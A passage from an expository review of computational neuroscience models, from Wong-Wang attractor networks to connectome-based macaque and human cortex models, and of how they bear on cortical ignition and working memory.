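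J and K include the effect of shared inhibition. Suppose each group excites itself with strength p and the other with a weaker strength q. The inhibitory neurons respond almost linearly to both groups, so they subtract c(S₁ + S₂) from the input to each. The net input to group 1 is then (p − c)S₁ − (c − q)S₂, so J = p − c and K = c − q. Each group appears to inhibit the other directly, but it does so by exciting inhibitory neurons that act on both. Strong self-excitation offsets this inhibition in the more active group but not in the less active one, so a small lead grows.

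With J = 0.2609, K = 0.0497 and I₀ = 0.3255 nanoamps, and a = 270 spikes per second per nanoamp, b = 108 spikes per second and d = 0.154 seconds, the equations have three attractors when there is no stimulus. Both groups can rest at about 1.8 spikes per second, or either one can fire at about 20 while the other stays near 0.5. If K is zero, so that neither group suppresses the other, the resting state disappears and both groups climb to about 22 spikes per second. With K still at zero, lowering I₀ to 0.32 nanoamps restores the resting state, but each group then switches on or off independently, and both can be on together.

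### Slow addition, then a stable choice

A stimulus that adds a current of 0.0156 nanoamps to both groups, equivalent to dots with zero coherence, removes the resting state. The two choice attractors remain, with a saddle between them. A saddle is a fixed point that attracts the network along one direction and repels it along another. This one attracts states in which the groups are equally active and repels the network when their activity differs. Activity in both groups therefore rises together at first, and then noise or a small advantage in the input separates them.

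Near the saddle, the difference grows slowly, which lets the network accumulate evidence. With the constants above, channel closing and saturation reduce a small difference at a rate of about 17.4 per second, while feedback increases it at about 21.7 per second. The net growth rate is therefore about 4.3 per second, which gives a time constant of about 230 milliseconds. A difference would take nearly 0.8 seconds to grow thirtyfold, although the slowest process in the model has a time constant of only 100 milliseconds. New input can increase or reduce the difference while it is still small, but weak input can no longer change the outcome once the network is well inside one basin of attraction.

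Wang demonstrated both phases in the spiking network by reversing the direction of the dots during a trial. At 6.4 percent coherence, an early reversal changed the proportion of choices, but later reversals had steadily less effect, and those after about 700 milliseconds had almost none. A reversed signal with coherence above 70 to 80 percent still overturned the choice after one second, because an input that strong leaves the network with only one attractor.

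The model also reproduces the monkeys' timing. Wang counted a decision when one group reached 15 spikes a second, which took about 200 milliseconds at high coherence and 800 at low coherence. Wong and Wang explain why mistakes take longer than correct choices. When the dots favour one direction, the network starts in the basin for that choice. To make an error, it has to cross into the other basin, which takes it close to the saddle, where its activity changes slowly.

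Fast synapses shorten the time over which the circuit can add up evidence. In Wong and Wang's simulations, the coherence needed for 82 percent correct choices was 4.8 percent with no AMPA in the recurrent excitation, 6.1 percent when AMPA supplied a quarter of it, and 9.4 percent when it supplied half. With a larger AMPA share, the network began to oscillate. They prevented this by giving inhibition the same 2-millisecond decay as excitation, but even after careful tuning, decisions with AMPA alone rarely took longer than 200 milliseconds. Wang's formula for the memory time of a feedback loop, τ/(1 − w), where τ is the synaptic time constant and w is the strength of the feedback, shows why tuning helps so little. A memory of two seconds requires a w of 0.95 if the time constant is 100 milliseconds, but 0.999 if it is 2 milliseconds.

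After the dots disappear, the network stays in the chosen state instead of returning to rest, because the two high states also exist without a stimulus. This is hysteresis, which the 2003 and 2005 workspace papers did not test for. Wong and Wang calculated how the states change with stimulus strength, measured as the firing rate of the sensory neurons that provide the input. The resting state is stable up to about 7 spikes a second. Between 7 and 47, the network must move to one of the two choice states. Above 47, a state in which both groups fire strongly becomes stable, and the circuit can fail to choose.

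These results apply to detection only with some care. In the middle range, every sufficiently long trial ends in a high state, so trials differ in which group is active, not in whether ignition occurs. Some trials stay at rest only if the stimulus is weak or brief. With 200-millisecond stimuli, Wang found that on many trials neither group reached its high state and the network returned to rest. Having attractors also does not make the transition sudden. With a weak stimulus, the circuit takes most of a second to move between states, far slower than the abrupt divergence in recordings of ignition.

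### How strong the recurrent excitation must be

Wong and Wang varied the strength of the connections within each group, expressed as a multiple of the baseline, and found four kinds of behaviour.

| Strength within a group | Choice during the stimulus | Activity after the stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.58 | None | Returns to rest |
| 1.58 to 1.60 | Slow, at low firing rates | Returns to rest |
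| 1.60 to 1.86 | One group wins | The chosen group stays active |
| Above 1.86 | No stimulus forces a choice, because the groups can always stay equal | High states remain possible |

The second row is a network that chooses without remembering, the counterpart of the one-population network at w = 0.6.

When the strength was lowered from 1.7 to 1.4, the spiking network lost its persistent activity and its ability to choose at low coherence, and its firing rose gradually for only 200 or 300 milliseconds. *Reproducing a decision-making network in a virtual visual discrimination task*, a later replication, found the same losses. Raising the strength to 1.8 made the network faster but less accurate. At 6.4 percent coherence, it chose correctly on 60 percent of trials instead of 72 percent.

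The useful range is fairly narrow, and the groups must also match. Wang weakened the internal connections of one group by 5 percent in a network with strength 1.8. That group's persistent rate dropped from 42 to 24 spikes a second, and at zero coherence the network picked the other group on 74 percent of trials. Wang regards the circuit as reasonably robust because the bias grew gradually. He also suggests neurons could correct such mismatches by adjusting their synapses to keep long-term firing rates similar. The circuit needs less tuning than a perfect adder of evidence, but it probably needs some process that keeps its groups balanced.

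Individual areas may not need this much feedback. In *Controlling brain dynamics*, Ye, Feng and Li (2023) keep a third equation for the inhibitory population. In their version, an isolated area has several stable states only if its self-excitation exceeds 0.465 nanoamps. They set self-excitation to 0.3 nanoamps or less in every area, so persistent activity in their model depends on loops between areas.

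### Variable firing and silent memory

Steady firing may be less common than the recordings that inspired these models suggest. Verduzco-Flores, Bodner and colleagues (2009), in *Working Memory Cells' Behavior May Be Explained by Cross-Regional Networks with Synaptic Facilitation*, note that many neurons speed up or slow down during a memory delay, and that these seem to be more common than neurons with a constant rate. Some neurons respond to the picture or during the animal's response but fire at their baseline rate in between. The same neuron can also behave differently from trial to trial. They argue that a network with fixed synapses and two stable firing rates typically fails to reproduce this variety.

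Their own model adds facilitation, a temporary strengthening of synapses that have recently been active. Firing raises the calcium level, the calcium strengthens the feedback, and the feedback changes the firing. Networks of two or four coupled populations produced steady, rising, falling and suppressed firing, with statistics similar to those of monkey neurons.

A more radical proposal leaves out persistent firing. Neurons that responded to a picture would return to rest, but their synapses would stay stronger for a while. A later input to all the groups would then excite the strengthened group most, recovering the memory. In the one-population equation, w remains high after r has fallen, so a pulse that would normally fail can ignite the network. Information could therefore survive a delay without a high-firing attractor.

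The circuit models already answer part of this criticism, because they don't predict that every neuron will fire steadily. In Wang's 1999 network, the least excitable neurons responded only to the input pulse and then fell silent, while the population as a whole stayed active. Neurons in Brunel and Wang's memory state also fired highly irregularly. Wang accepts that slow facilitation could be another source of the slow dynamics, so the theory does not depend on NMDA receptors alone. Facilitation can coexist with attractors, as in Verduzco-Flores and colleagues' model, which has stable states of persistent firing.

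None of this settles how much of a monkey's memory depends on continuous firing. The question matters less for ignition, because an ignited state need not last nearly as long as the delays in memory tasks. A silent trace could not be an ignited content, since neurons that have returned to rest broadcast nothing to other areas. It could still affect which content ignites next by lowering the threshold for the group whose synapses it has strengthened.

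## Signal propagation in a macaque cortex model without sustained activity

The workspace simulations of 2003 and 2005 had four areas in a row, and the modellers chose how strongly those areas excited one another. Real cortex has far more areas, and the connections between them vary greatly in strength. In *Inter-areal balanced amplification enhances signal propagation in a large-scale circuit model*, Joglekar, Mejias and colleagues (2017) asked whether a signal could cross such a network from the first visual area to the prefrontal cortex. In their model, published in *Neuron* in 2018, prefrontal areas respond only when the input is strong enough. This looks like ignition, although the model was not designed to sustain activity after the input ends.

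### A cortex wired from tracer injections

The connection strengths come from experiments in which anatomists injected a tracer into one area of a macaque's cortex. The tracer travels backwards along axons and labels the neurons that project to that area. If 10 percent of the labelled neurons lie in one source area, the model gives the connection from that source a weight of 0.1. The data cover 29 areas across the occipital, temporal, parietal and frontal lobes, and the weights span five orders of magnitude. About half of the connections are feedback.

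Feedforward connections tend to start in the upper layers of cortex and feedback connections in the deep layers, so the layers of origin give each area a position in the hierarchy, h, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Neurons near the top have six to seven times as many spines, the small protrusions that receive excitatory input. The model therefore strengthens excitation as h increases. In the rate version, each area has one excitatory and one inhibitory population, with firing rates E and I:

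τ_E dE/dt = −E + β_E [(1 + ηh)(w_EE E + μ_EE L) − w_EI I + input]₊

τ_I dI/dt = −I + β_I [(1 + ηh)(w_IE E + μ_IE L) − w_II I + input]₊

L is the sum of the other areas' excitatory rates, each multiplied by its tracer weight. The w terms are connection strengths within the area, and the two μ terms set the overall strength of long-distance excitation. The constant η is 0.68, so excitation is 68 percent stronger at the top of the hierarchy than at the bottom. The brackets set negative drive to zero. Above zero, the response rises linearly with no upper limit, unlike the S-curve in the one-population equation.

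Every area needs its inhibitory neurons to stay stable. With β_E = 0.066 and w_EE = 24.3, each unit of excitatory firing in V1, the first visual area, produces about 1.6 units of drive to the same population, more than the one unit lost to decay.

### Dying out or running away

Joglekar and colleagues stimulated V1 for 250 milliseconds and recorded the peak response in area 24c, at the top of the hierarchy. The signal shrank by four orders of magnitude on the way when μ_EE was 34, and firing in both areas grew exponentially when it was 36. No value in between gave a realistic response.

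Deleting the feedback connections removed the sharp transition, and after that, stronger coupling just delivered a larger signal. A chain without loops multiplies the signal once at each step, but a loop multiplies it again on every round, so the signal keeps growing once the gain per round exceeds 1. In the one-population equation, the S-curve levels off and turns this growth into a stable high state. The threshold-linear equations have no ceiling, so the same excess feedback makes activity grow without limit.

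### A pulse that grows and then fades

Their solution extends balanced amplification, which earlier researchers had described for small local circuits. They illustrate the local version with one excitatory and one inhibitory population that share a time constant. In the strong setting, each unit of excitatory firing adds 6 units of drive to the excitatory population and 4.29 to the inhibitory one. Each unit of inhibitory firing subtracts 6.7 from the excitatory population and 4.71 from the inhibitory one.

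Suppose a brief input raises the excitatory rate to 1 while the inhibitory rate is still 0. Self-excitation of 6 outweighs decay of 1, so the excitatory rate climbs steeply, and the inhibitory rate follows with a lag. The excitatory rate stops growing when the inhibitory rate reaches about 74.6 percent of it (5/6.7). That ratio keeps rising toward 75.1 percent (4.29/5.71), which is just enough to make the excitatory rate fall. Solving the equations gives an excitatory peak of about 5.5 after a little over two time constants, followed by a return to zero. In the weak setting, where self-excitation is 4.45 instead of 6 and inhibition is 4.7 instead of 6.7, the peak is only about 2.2.

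Balanced amplification therefore differs from a self-sustaining loop. A surplus of excitation over inhibition raises activity in both populations, but the effects of their joint activity almost cancel and cannot create a new surplus. The difference between 74.6 and 75.1 percent is very small. If inhibition of the excitatory population falls by 1 percent, from 6.7 to 6.63, the inhibitory rate no longer catches up and both rates grow without limit.

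To apply the idea to the whole cortex, Joglekar and colleagues raised long-distance excitation (μ_EE) from 33.7 to 51.5 and local inhibition (w_EI) from 19.7 to 25.2. They adjusted the input so that V1 peaked at about 100 spikes a second above background with both sets of values.

| Area | Peak rise, weak setting (spikes/s) | Peak rise, strong setting (spikes/s) |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (first visual area) | 100 | 100 |
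| V4 (higher visual area) | 3.6 | 65.6 |
| TEO (temporal cortex) | 1.1 | 37.7 |
| 9/46d (prefrontal cortex) | 0.056 | 5.8 |
| 24c (top of the hierarchy) | 0.006 | 1.0 |

The signal loss between V1 and 24c fell from more than 10,000-fold to about 100-fold. This improvement persisted when the excitation gradient was removed, when all connections were made symmetrical, or when the weakest connections were deleted until half the original density remained. Even so, the strong setting raises the firing rate in 24c by only 1 spike per second, over a background of 10.

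### Spiking neurons and a narrow margin

The spiking version has 2,000 neurons in each of the 29 areas, and signals between areas are delayed in proportion to the measured distances. Each spike shifts the receiving neuron's voltage instantly, so the synapses have no slow component like the NMDA current. When a 150-millisecond pulse entered V1 in the weak setting, activity spread along the visual pathway into the temporal lobe and barely beyond. In the strong setting, it also reached parietal areas and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Joglekar and colleagues found the same difference with an 8-millisecond pulse, after increasing the connection strengths so that the neurons fired more synchronously.

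Lima, Shimoura and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Inter-areal Balanced Amplification Enhances Signal Propagation in a Large-Scale Circuit Model*, rebuilt both versions in a different simulator. They reproduced the local circuit, the improvement in the rate model and, almost exactly, the responses to the 150-millisecond pulse. In the rate model, the peak response in 24c was at first too high when coupling was weak. The original code contains a rule, not mentioned in the original article, that stops any population's rate from falling below its background level. Adding the rule restored the match. They also had to estimate the local circuit's time constants and the spiking network's background noise.

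The results for the 8-millisecond pulse matched the original less well. Peak rates in the early visual areas were about ten times higher than in the original. Several areas in the middle of the hierarchy amplified the signal less, and the highest areas hardly amplified it at all. The results also varied with the random seed, which determines a simulation's random connections and noise. Depending on the seed, activity stopped short of certain areas, reached area 24c, or became epileptic-like in high-level areas. Lima and colleagues saw the same sensitivity when they ran the original code, in which the seed was fixed, so their own parameter estimates can't fully explain it.

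They still count the replication as a success because strong amplification carried the signal further in every version. But they conclude that the right balance is harder to reach than the original article suggests, and that a real cortex may need a process to maintain it. The 1 percent margin in the local circuit supports this conclusion.

In real cortex, sensory areas respond and recover quickly, while association areas change slowly. Another drawback of strong balanced amplification is that it removes this difference, as Li, Li and Wang (2025) report in *A hierarchy of time constants and reliable signal propagation in the marmoset*. Their model of the marmoset cortex keeps association areas slow and still transmits signals well by increasing long-distance input to both excitatory and inhibitory neurons and operating just short of runaway activity.

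### An input threshold for prefrontal cortex

The result that resembles ignition comes from the spiking model in the strong setting. Joglekar and colleagues varied the current entering V1 from 70 to 120 picoamps and measured peak firing in 16 areas. Weak currents activated only early visual areas. As the current increased, activity reached the temporal lobe, then the parietal lobe, and finally the prefrontal areas, which all began to respond at similar current strengths.

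Without feedback connections, the signal did not reach the prefrontal cortex even at high currents. Shuffling the connection strengths while keeping the same connections made the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes respond along similar curves and removed the threshold. So the late prefrontal response depends on the measured strengths. This is an advance over a model whose designers choose the connections between areas by hand.

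They compare the weak-input case to subliminal processing, in which a stimulus is too weak to ignite the network. They compare the network without feedback to preconscious processing, in which a strong stimulus goes unattended. The second comparison is loose, because inattention is temporary and leaves the connections intact. The preprint describes the threshold as "in support of" the ignition model. The published abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *From Signal Propagation to Consciousness*, uses the more cautious "consistent with", although a list of highlights still refers to support.

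A steep average curve is the only one of the four marks that the experiment addresses, and it appears only in the spiking version. The rate model cannot produce a threshold at all. BrainPy's *(Joglekar, et. al, 2018): Inter-areal Balanced Amplification Figure 2*, a public re-implementation, includes the background floors that Lima and colleagues found. Let x stand for how far every population is above its background, W for all the connections and u for the stimulus. The equations then become:

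τ dx/dt = −x + [Wx + u]₊

Doubling u doubles x at every moment, so there is no input strength at which the network switches on. The network also can't have a second attractor without a stimulus, because if some nonzero x could sustain itself, so could half or a tenth of it, and the background state would no longer be stable. The replication illustrates the proportionality, since its V1 peak was about 10 percent higher than the original's and the responses of the other areas were higher by about the same percentage.

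The threshold must therefore come from the spiking neurons, which fire only when their input is large enough. Such thresholds can add up along a hierarchy without any loop. In a chain where each area passes on twice the part of its input that exceeds 1, an input of 2.1 becomes 2.2, 2.4, 2.8 and then 3.6, while an input of 1.9 becomes 1.8, 1.6, 1.2, 0.4 and then nothing. Nearly equal inputs thus end up far apart, yet activity still stops when the stimulus does. In the macaque model, the signal needs feedback to reach the prefrontal cortex, but feedback can amplify a brief pulse without sustaining it. The early brain responses that Sergent and colleagues recorded in people likewise grew nonlinearly, probably because of local loops, without splitting into two groups.

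Joglekar and colleagues divided each area's response by its own largest response, so a small rise and a large one can look alike on the plot. They also averaged five runs at each current and did not report the distribution of single runs, so the curves would not show whether activity reached the prefrontal cortex in some runs but not others. The replication shows that outcomes can vary between seeds, but it did not repeat the threshold test or report how often each outcome occurred. The extreme outcome it describes, epileptic-like firing, is not ignition in the GNW sense.

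Peak rates cannot show persistence, because a brief pulse and a state that lasts for seconds can have the same peak. In the rate model, the strong setting makes responses in some areas last longer, but they still decay to background. Sustained activity in the spiking model would be surprising, because Wang found that loops with only fast synapses need unrealistically high firing rates to keep going. Joglekar and colleagues suggest adding NMDA receptors to the top-down connections to study how prefrontal activity might amplify activity in lower areas. Later models in which areas sustain activity together or ignite include those in Mejías and Wang's *Mechanisms of distributed working memory in a large-scale network of macaque neocortex* (2022) and Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues' *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (2025).

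The timing also fits a passing pulse. In the 8-millisecond experiment, the shortest route from V1 along reasonably strong connections predicted when each area would begin to respond. The prediction assumes that signals travel at 3.5 metres a second and spend one millisecond in each area, so 35 millimetres of axon adds 10 milliseconds. Such a wave crosses the cortex within tens of milliseconds, whereas human recordings of seen and missed stimuli diverge after 200 to 300 milliseconds.

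The simplest reading of the results Joglekar and colleagues report is that the prefrontal threshold determines how far a pulse travels and that the network has no second stable state. They did not, however, test for hysteresis by slowly raising and lowering the input.

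## Connectome-based models in which association cortex ignites

The macaque model of Joglekar and colleagues could carry a pulse from V1 to the prefrontal cortex, but it had no mechanism to sustain the activity there. Several other models take the connections between areas from anatomical data but give each area a circuit whose feedback can sustain firing, alone or with input from other areas. Most use the Wong-Wang equations. In these models, the connections between areas help determine where in the cortex a state of high activity can exist.

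### The core of the human connectome

A connectome is a map of the connections in a brain. *Cortical ignition dynamics is tightly linked to the core organisation* (Castro, El-Deredy and colleagues, 2020) simulated 66 regions of the human cortex, with connections averaged from brain scans of five men. Every region had the same internal properties, so only the wiring could make regions behave differently. A single number, G, scaled the strength of all the connections between regions. With the parameter values used, an isolated region has only one stable state.

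The simulations included no stimulus. For each value of G, the network started once from low activity and once from high activity, and ran until it settled. Below G = 0.945, all regions ended low in both runs, and above 2.545 nearly all ended high. Between these values the result depended on the starting point, so the network as a whole was bistable although no region was bistable by itself. The number of regions that could hold the high state rose gradually from 11 just above the lower limit to 59 at the upper limit.

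The 11 regions that ignited first are exactly the most tightly connected core of this connectome. Such a core is a set of regions in which each member's connections to the other members add up to at least some value s. Raising s removes weakly connected regions, and the last set left is the strongest core. It makes sense that these regions ignited first, because members of such a set return a large share of one another's excitation.

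Castro and colleagues then randomised the connectome in several ways. Every randomised version had a bistable range, so bistability does not require human wiring. But the human connectome ignited at a lower G than any of them, and its first group of ignited regions was smaller. Shuffling the connection weights removed the exact match between the core and the first ignited regions. In the human network, a region's depth in the core explained about 87 percent of the variance in the order of ignition, compared with 67 percent for the total strength of its incoming connections.

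These results show which regions could stay ignited, but not how a stimulus would ignite them, because in the bistable range a network that starts with low activity stays that way. The core's location also fits GNW theory poorly. The core includes the precuneus, the back of the cingulate cortex and the pericalcarine cortex, which contains the primary visual area, but no prefrontal region. In two other human connectomes, the first regions to ignite again largely matched each connectome's core, but some of the core regions were different.

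### Areas that sustain activity only together

Mejías and colleagues studied working memory in a model of 30 macaque areas. They kept every area's self-excitation at or below 0.42 nanoamps, too little for an isolated area to hold a memory. After a 500-millisecond input to V1, activity nonetheless persisted in frontal, temporal and parietal areas, while the early visual areas returned to rest.

A simplified version of their model explains why. If R is the average firing rate of all areas, its steady states satisfy

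R = φ((J + G)R + I)

where φ is an S-shaped function, J is the average self-excitation within an area, G is the strength of the connections between areas and I is the background input. This has the same form as the fixed-point condition of the one-population equation, with w = J + G. An area with w = 0.3 has one stable state. But if many such areas return excitation to one another with a strength of 0.7, the combined w is 1, and the group can stay active without input.

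Loops of this kind tend to ignite too many areas. Spine counts rise along the cortical hierarchy but level off toward the top. When self-excitation in the simplified model followed the same pattern, either every area stayed active or none did. Making feedback excitation slightly weaker than feedforward excitation confined the activity to some areas. In the full model, Mejías and colleagues achieved this by directing feedback connections partly onto inhibitory neurons, an assumption they call the counterstream inhibitory bias. Increasing the bias lowered firing in early sensory areas but left it high at the top of the hierarchy.

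Mouse cortex lacks this gradient of excitation, but a similar division is possible there. *Cell type-specific connectome predicts distributed working memory activity in the mouse brain* (Ding, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues, 2024) describes a 43-area model in which inhibition varies across areas instead. Frontal and lateral areas stayed active for more than ten seconds after a visual input. When the inhibitory bias was removed, sensory areas stayed active too. But with other parameter values, which let some areas sustain activity alone, the division survived without the bias.

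Connections between areas also seem to matter more than local differences in determining which areas stay active. Froudist-Walsh, Bliss and colleagues (2021), in *A dopamine gradient controls access to distributed working memory*, compared a 40-area macaque model with more than 90 recording studies. The model matched the recordings in 18 of the 19 areas with enough data. This agreement depended strongly on the measured connections (p = 0.0004 when these were shuffled), whereas shuffling the spine counts or the dopamine receptors made no significant difference.

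When a group of areas sustains activity jointly, a single area can recover after being silenced. Mejías and colleagues briefly silenced area 9/46d, in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and its activity returned afterward because the other areas had kept firing. In a version where each area held its memory alone, 9/46d lost it permanently. The jointly sustaining network also had many high states, each covering a different set of areas, though visual input could bring the network into only some of these states. The number of high states peaked at an intermediate strength of the connections between areas. With weak connections, groups of areas cannot support one another, and with very strong ones, every area takes the same state as the majority.

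### Detecting a faint stimulus in 40 areas

Working-memory models usually receive long, strong inputs, while ignition experiments use brief, faint ones. Klatzmann and colleagues adapted the model of Mejías and colleagues to simulate the detection of a brief, faint stimulus. Their version has 40 macaque areas, each with two excitatory populations and one inhibitory population. They kept the slow NMDA currents and added AMPA currents, which carry brief signals quickly.

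Klatzmann and colleagues raised each measured connection weight to the power 0.3 because the weakest connections would otherwise have almost no effect in their model. This compresses a 100,000-fold range of weights to roughly 30-fold. Excitation from other areas passes through a simplified dendrite, the branch on which a neuron receives input, and the model caps this current at 300 picoamps. Joglekar and colleagues' rate model had no such cap.

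Each area also receives a constant background current and random noise. Areas in the top three quarters of the hierarchy receive an additional weak excitatory current that represents vigilance, much like the activating current in the 2005 workspace simulation.

On each trial, Klatzmann and colleagues injected a weak current into one excitatory population in V1 for 50 milliseconds. V1 responded more to stronger currents and returned to baseline soon after the stimulus ended, whether or not the rest of the cortex ignited. In area 9/46d, activity reached a high state about 200 milliseconds after the stimulus on some trials and fell back to baseline on others. They counted a trial as a hit if the average rate in 9/46d exceeded 15 spikes a second during the last 500 milliseconds. Frontal and parietal areas fired at about 40 spikes a second on hits and at about 5 or less on misses.

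Hits and misses at the same stimulus strength differed only in the random noise. A weak stimulus produced hits on about 20 percent of trials and a strong one on about 80 percent, and the hit rate followed an S-shaped curve in between. The prefrontal rate on hits was the same for weak and strong stimuli. The average response therefore rises steeply with stimulus strength because hits become more frequent, and the distribution of responses across trials has two peaks.

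Klatzmann and colleagues also applied to their model the statistical test that Sergent and colleagues had used on human brain waves. A two-peaked distribution fitted the simulated activity best from about 100 milliseconds after the stimulus, earlier than in people, where this happened at 250 to 300 milliseconds. Klatzmann and colleagues compared the model's timing with that of monkeys, whose prefrontal responses begin after about 60 milliseconds and peak at 150 to 200. The comparison is loose because the model leaves out the time signals take to travel along axons.

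The pattern of activity across areas also became stable over time. Klatzmann and colleagues trained classifiers to tell hits from misses using the activity in all areas except 9/46d. Classifiers trained on activity between 100 and 400 milliseconds worked throughout that period. Some trained on earlier activity did worse than chance on later activity, which means that part of the early pattern had reversed. Human recordings show similar reversals. In the model, they may arise because the ignited areas, on balance, inhibit the areas below them.

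### How the noise decides a trial

To explain why identical stimuli lead to different outcomes, Klatzmann and colleagues reduced the model to a single area with one excitatory and one inhibitory population. They kept only the NMDA part of the excitation, which left two variables, the fractions of open excitatory and inhibitory channels.

A phase portrait plots excitation against inhibition, so each point is a possible state of the network. Excitation stops changing when the state is on one curve, and inhibition stops changing when it is on another. Where the curves cross, neither variable changes, so each crossing is a fixed point. Without a stimulus there are three crossings, with excitation close to 0, at about 0.2 and close to 0.5. The outer two are attractors, and the middle one repels the network.

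The stimulus raises the excitation curve until only the high crossing remains. With the low state gone, activity moves toward the high state from any starting level, so every trial would be a hit if the stimulus lasted long enough. When the stimulus ends after 50 milliseconds, the curves return to their original positions and the low state reappears. Activity continues to the high state if excitation has passed the middle crossing by then, and otherwise falls back to the low state.

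Noise makes activity rise faster on some trials than on others, so trials with the same stimulus end on different sides of the middle crossing. A stronger stimulus shifts the curve further, so activity passes that crossing in time on more trials. Klatzmann and colleagues call this a dynamic bifurcation because the number of attractors changes during the trial.

The one-population equation with w = 1 behaves the same way. A pulse of 0.5 that lasts 0.8 time constants, just short of the critical duration, leaves activity so close to the threshold that very little noise can push it to either side. In the 2005 workspace simulation, only the network's state when the stimulus arrived determined the outcome. In the connectome-based model, noise also acts while the stimulus is present and while the signal travels up the hierarchy.

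The phase portrait is a simplified explanation of the full model. In the reduced circuit, the stimulus acts directly on the bistable area, whereas in the 40-area network it enters V1 and reaches 9/46d through other areas. A single-area model also cannot show whether the two stable states come from loops within an area or, as in the model of Mejías and colleagues, between areas.

Klatzmann and colleagues did not test for hysteresis by slowly raising and lowering the input, but the phase portrait implies it. A strong enough input leaves only the high state, which still exists when the input returns to zero.

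### Three regimes

Tracer data show which areas project to which, but not whether the connections end on excitatory or inhibitory neurons, or which receptors they use. Klatzmann and colleagues therefore searched over the share of excitation carried by NMDA receptors and the share that reaches excitatory neurons, separately for feedforward and feedback connections.

Most real pathways mix the two types. The model sets each pathway's mixture by the percentage of its projecting neurons that lie in the upper layers of cortex. This is 72 percent for the pathway from V1 to V2 and 4 percent for the pathway from LIP, a parietal area, back to V2. The pathway from LIP to 9/46d has 45 percent, an almost even mixture.

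After a strong 50-millisecond stimulus, activity in the simulated networks either returned to baseline everywhere (no bistability), persisted in every area (whole-cortex bistability), or persisted only in association areas while sensory areas returned to baseline. Klatzmann and colleagues call the third pattern subnetwork bistability and used it for their main simulations because it agrees best with recordings.

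Subnetwork bistability required feedforward connections that mainly excite excitatory neurons through AMPA receptors. Feedback connections had to reach both kinds of neuron and use NMDA receptors to a greater extent. Klatzmann and colleagues give these values for their main simulations:

| Connections | NMDA share | Share reaching excitatory neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, between areas | 0 | 100% |
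| Feedback, between areas | 80% | 1.5% |
| Excitation within a population | 91% | 100% |

Although the feedback value is only 1.5 percent, feedback still delivers a noticeable excitatory current, because the model makes connections between areas about 140 times as strong when they end on excitatory neurons as when they end on inhibitory ones. The net effect of feedback on lower areas is slightly inhibitory, which agrees with a recent experiment that Klatzmann and colleagues cite.

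With this combination, fast feedforward excitation rises before inhibition can stop it, and the signal reaches the association areas. A separate search for networks that ignite within a realistic 130 to 200 milliseconds led to nearly the same values. Inhibitory feedback then prevents the ignited areas from keeping the sensory areas active. In the mouse model, removing the inhibitory bias kept sensory areas active too, which suggests how whole-cortex bistability can arise. Feedforward connections that mostly reached inhibitory neurons would presumably stop the signal early.

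In Klatzmann and colleagues' model, AMPA receptors also carry a substantial current in the feedback connections. When the researchers cut every connection between areas except the one from LIP to V2 and stimulated LIP for 10 milliseconds, the AMPA current in V2 peaked at more than five times the NMDA current. The NMDA current can still deliver more total charge because it decays with a time constant of 60 milliseconds, compared with 2 for the AMPA current. The model keeps the asymmetry of the 2003 and 2005 workspace simulations, but not their complete separation of the two receptors.

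### Slow receptors within each area

The mix of receptors within each area also affected firing rates. When NMDA receptors carried only 20 percent of local excitation, frontal and parietal areas still sustained activity, but at an average of 173 spikes a second. At 80 percent, they averaged a more realistic 40. This fits Wang's earlier finding that loops with AMPA receptors alone need unrealistically high rates to sustain activity.

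Bistability disappeared when NMDA receptors carried all the local excitation. Klatzmann and colleagues suggest that some fast excitation helps to activate the slow NMDA receptors. Fast excitation may not always be necessary, because Wang's 1999 network sustained activity with NMDA receptors alone.

The result also bears on a conflict between studies of working memory, which emphasise NMDA receptors in the prefrontal cortex, where activity has to last, and theories of conscious perception, which emphasise them in feedback connections. Many feedback connections end in sensory areas, so sensory cortex should have many NMDA receptors too. In the model, the share of excitation carried by NMDA receptors fell from low to high areas of the hierarchy (r = −0.71 over 40 areas). Local connections had the same NMDA share everywhere, so the gradient came from long-distance input, which contains more feedback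 in low areas and more feedforward excitation in high ones. In the parameter sets that Klatzmann and colleagues used to illustrate the other two regimes, the NMDA share rose instead.

They tested this prediction on receptor measurements. In *Gradients of neurotransmitter receptor expression in the macaque cortex*, Froudist-Walsh, Xu and colleagues (2023) had measured 14 types of receptor across 109 areas in thin slices of brain, using radioactive molecules that bind to the receptors. Dividing receptor density by neuron density gives an estimate of receptors per neuron. Both NMDA and AMPA receptors per neuron increase toward the top of the hierarchy, but AMPA receptors increase by a larger proportion. The NMDA share therefore falls, with a correlation of −0.81 with hierarchical position. Both lines of research could therefore be partly right, since a prefrontal neuron has more NMDA receptors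 than a sensory neuron, but they make up a smaller share of its total.

The correlation is strong, but it rests on at most 40 of the 109 areas, because researchers had calculated a position in the hierarchy for only 40. The reported p-value, 2 × 10⁻⁸, matches an ordinary correlation test on about 32 areas. Such a test treats areas as independent, but neighbouring areas tend to be alike. Froudist-Walsh and colleagues corrected for this in their earlier analyses, and a similar correction here would probably make the result less extreme.

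Studies of human brains had already found a falling NMDA share, as Klatzmann and colleagues acknowledge, so the direction of the gradient was not surprising. The measurements combine all the receptors in a piece of cortex, so they can't show how many belong to feedback synapses and how many to local ones. The model implies that the NMDA share is lowest in feedforward connections, higher in feedback connections and highest in local ones. Nobody has yet measured this directly, and a different ordering would count against the proposed mechanism.

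As a further check, Klatzmann and colleagues adjusted only the local NMDA share in each area to match the receptor data. Association areas still ignited and sensory areas still did not. Before this adjustment, they removed a constant difference between the model and the data, which they attribute to connections missing from the model, so the check supports the slope of the gradient more than its absolute level.

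### What was fitted and what followed

Klatzmann and colleagues tuned the model to make area 9/46d bistable, so its two outcomes were built in. They did not set the other areas individually, but about 17 of the 40 showed the same switch. This is the main result the connectome adds, because a model with four areas in a row cannot show how far a high state spreads.

The division between sensory and association cortex is only partly a prediction of the model. The modelers chose the parameter regime because it keeps sensory areas from staying active, and they applied the vigilance current only to the upper part of the hierarchy. That current alone cannot explain which areas ignite, since it reaches 30 areas and at least 13 of them did not ignite. The precise pattern of ignition must depend on other features, including the wiring and the spine counts.

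In The Transmitter's *The missing half of the neurodynamical systems theory*, Wang calls this kind of boundary a "bifurcation in space". Neighbouring areas have similar circuits and many connections, yet only some of them can hold a high-activity state. In an ordinary bifurcation, a parameter changes over time or between experiments, whereas here the circuit's properties change from one area to the next, and a small difference can put an area on the other side of the boundary. Mejías and colleagues found a gap in firing rates between areas with and without sustained activity, and report that it did not require fine tuning.

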